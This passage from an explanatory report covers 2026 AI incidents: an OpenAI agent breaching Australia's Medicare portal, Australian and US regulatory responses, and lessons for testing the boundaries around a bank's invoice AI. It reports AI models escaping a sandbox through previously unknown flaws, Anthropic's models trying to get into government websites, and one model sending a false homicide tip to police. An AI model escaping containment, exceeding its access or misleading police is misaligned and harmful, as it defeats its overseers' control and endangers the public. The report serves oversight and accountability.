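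Kwon, a named executive, explained to the committee what had happened, which is one part of accountability. There has been little of the other part, bearing the consequences. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the breach.

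### What governments and companies did next

Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that, at the time of the breach, AI incidents of this kind in Australia became public only if the developer chose to disclose them. At the October hearing, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would already notify the authorities within days.

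On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. As of December, it planned to introduce the legislation in 2027.

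Some of the recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that the government only "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Another is to consider a criminal offence for a company that develops an AI model which causes harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The proposed offence would apply only after an AI had caused harm, whereas a broker can break the US market access rule before anything goes wrong.

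The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny lists Services Australia among the agencies that helped run the review. Services Australia knows the portal best, but it also owned the system that failed to detect the breach and the inbox where OpenAI's email sat. Outsiders cannot tell how the review dealt with the system or the inbox.

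The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the independent checks and how anyone would know the checkers were capable. A small public team will find it hard to contain and test models that can find flaws unknown to a system's makers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the FTC wants marketing material and documents on security incidents and safeguards, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before.

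Consumer protection law addresses a failed test only indirectly, since Hugging Face was not a consumer misled by an advertisement. It could still apply if a company has overstated its safeguards to customers. An FTC subpoena also lets the agency, rather than the company, choose which documents to examine, unlike the review that OpenAI limited to seven days in July.

Other US responses have been voluntary. They include a White House accord with AI companies, commitments to embed outside evaluators in those companies, and OpenAI's call for safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outside evaluators could test such an argument if they are free to choose what to examine and to publish what they find. If the company can narrow or end their assignment, they have much less independence than a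 bank examiner.

The problem continued after the July disclosures. Engadget reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites and that one sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. Policymakers were already worried about such incidents when the FSB strengthened its advice on human oversight that month.

### Checking the boundary and assigning responsibility

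Anthropic and Irregular believed that Anthropic's models had no internet access, and the models mostly believed it too. Any claim that an AI is separate from the systems that execute likewise depends on how people have set up networks, accounts and permissions. It can be false from the first day or become false after an update, so a supervisor needs to know who last tested the boundary and what has changed since.

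The tester should be independent of whoever built the boundary. Irregular was a separate company from Anthropic, but it had supplied the test environment, so it could not check it independently. A bank would have the same problem if the vendor of its invoice AI certified that the product could not make payments.

Independent testing would probably have found Anthropic's open connection. It might not have found the flaws that OpenAI's models used, because OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox and the flaws were previously unknown. A test can show that an AI cannot use the routes the tester tries, but not that no other routes exist. A firm also needs people whose job is to notice a failure, stop the AI and tell those affected.

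It has to appoint them before anything goes wrong. The table applies this to the bank's invoice AI.

| Job | What happened in 2026 | What the bank could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Test the boundary | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular found the open connection before testing | Someone independent of the vendor and the payments team uses the AI's account to try to send a payment, and repeats the test after each update |
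| Act on warnings | One OpenAI team saw signs in May that the leaders handling the July problem did not fully understand | Every blocked attempt to reach the payment system goes to a named officer |
| Stop the AI | OpenAI clarified who could stop or restart a run after the breach | That officer can suspend the AI without the project manager's consent |
| Tell those affected | OpenAI emailed a public inbox 83 days after the Medicare breach | The vendor must tell a named contact at the bank within a fixed time, even if it does not yet have all the facts |

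If a vendor runs the AI, the contract should specify which company does each job. Anthropic chose to act as if it alone were responsible, but a bank cannot count on its vendor to do the same.
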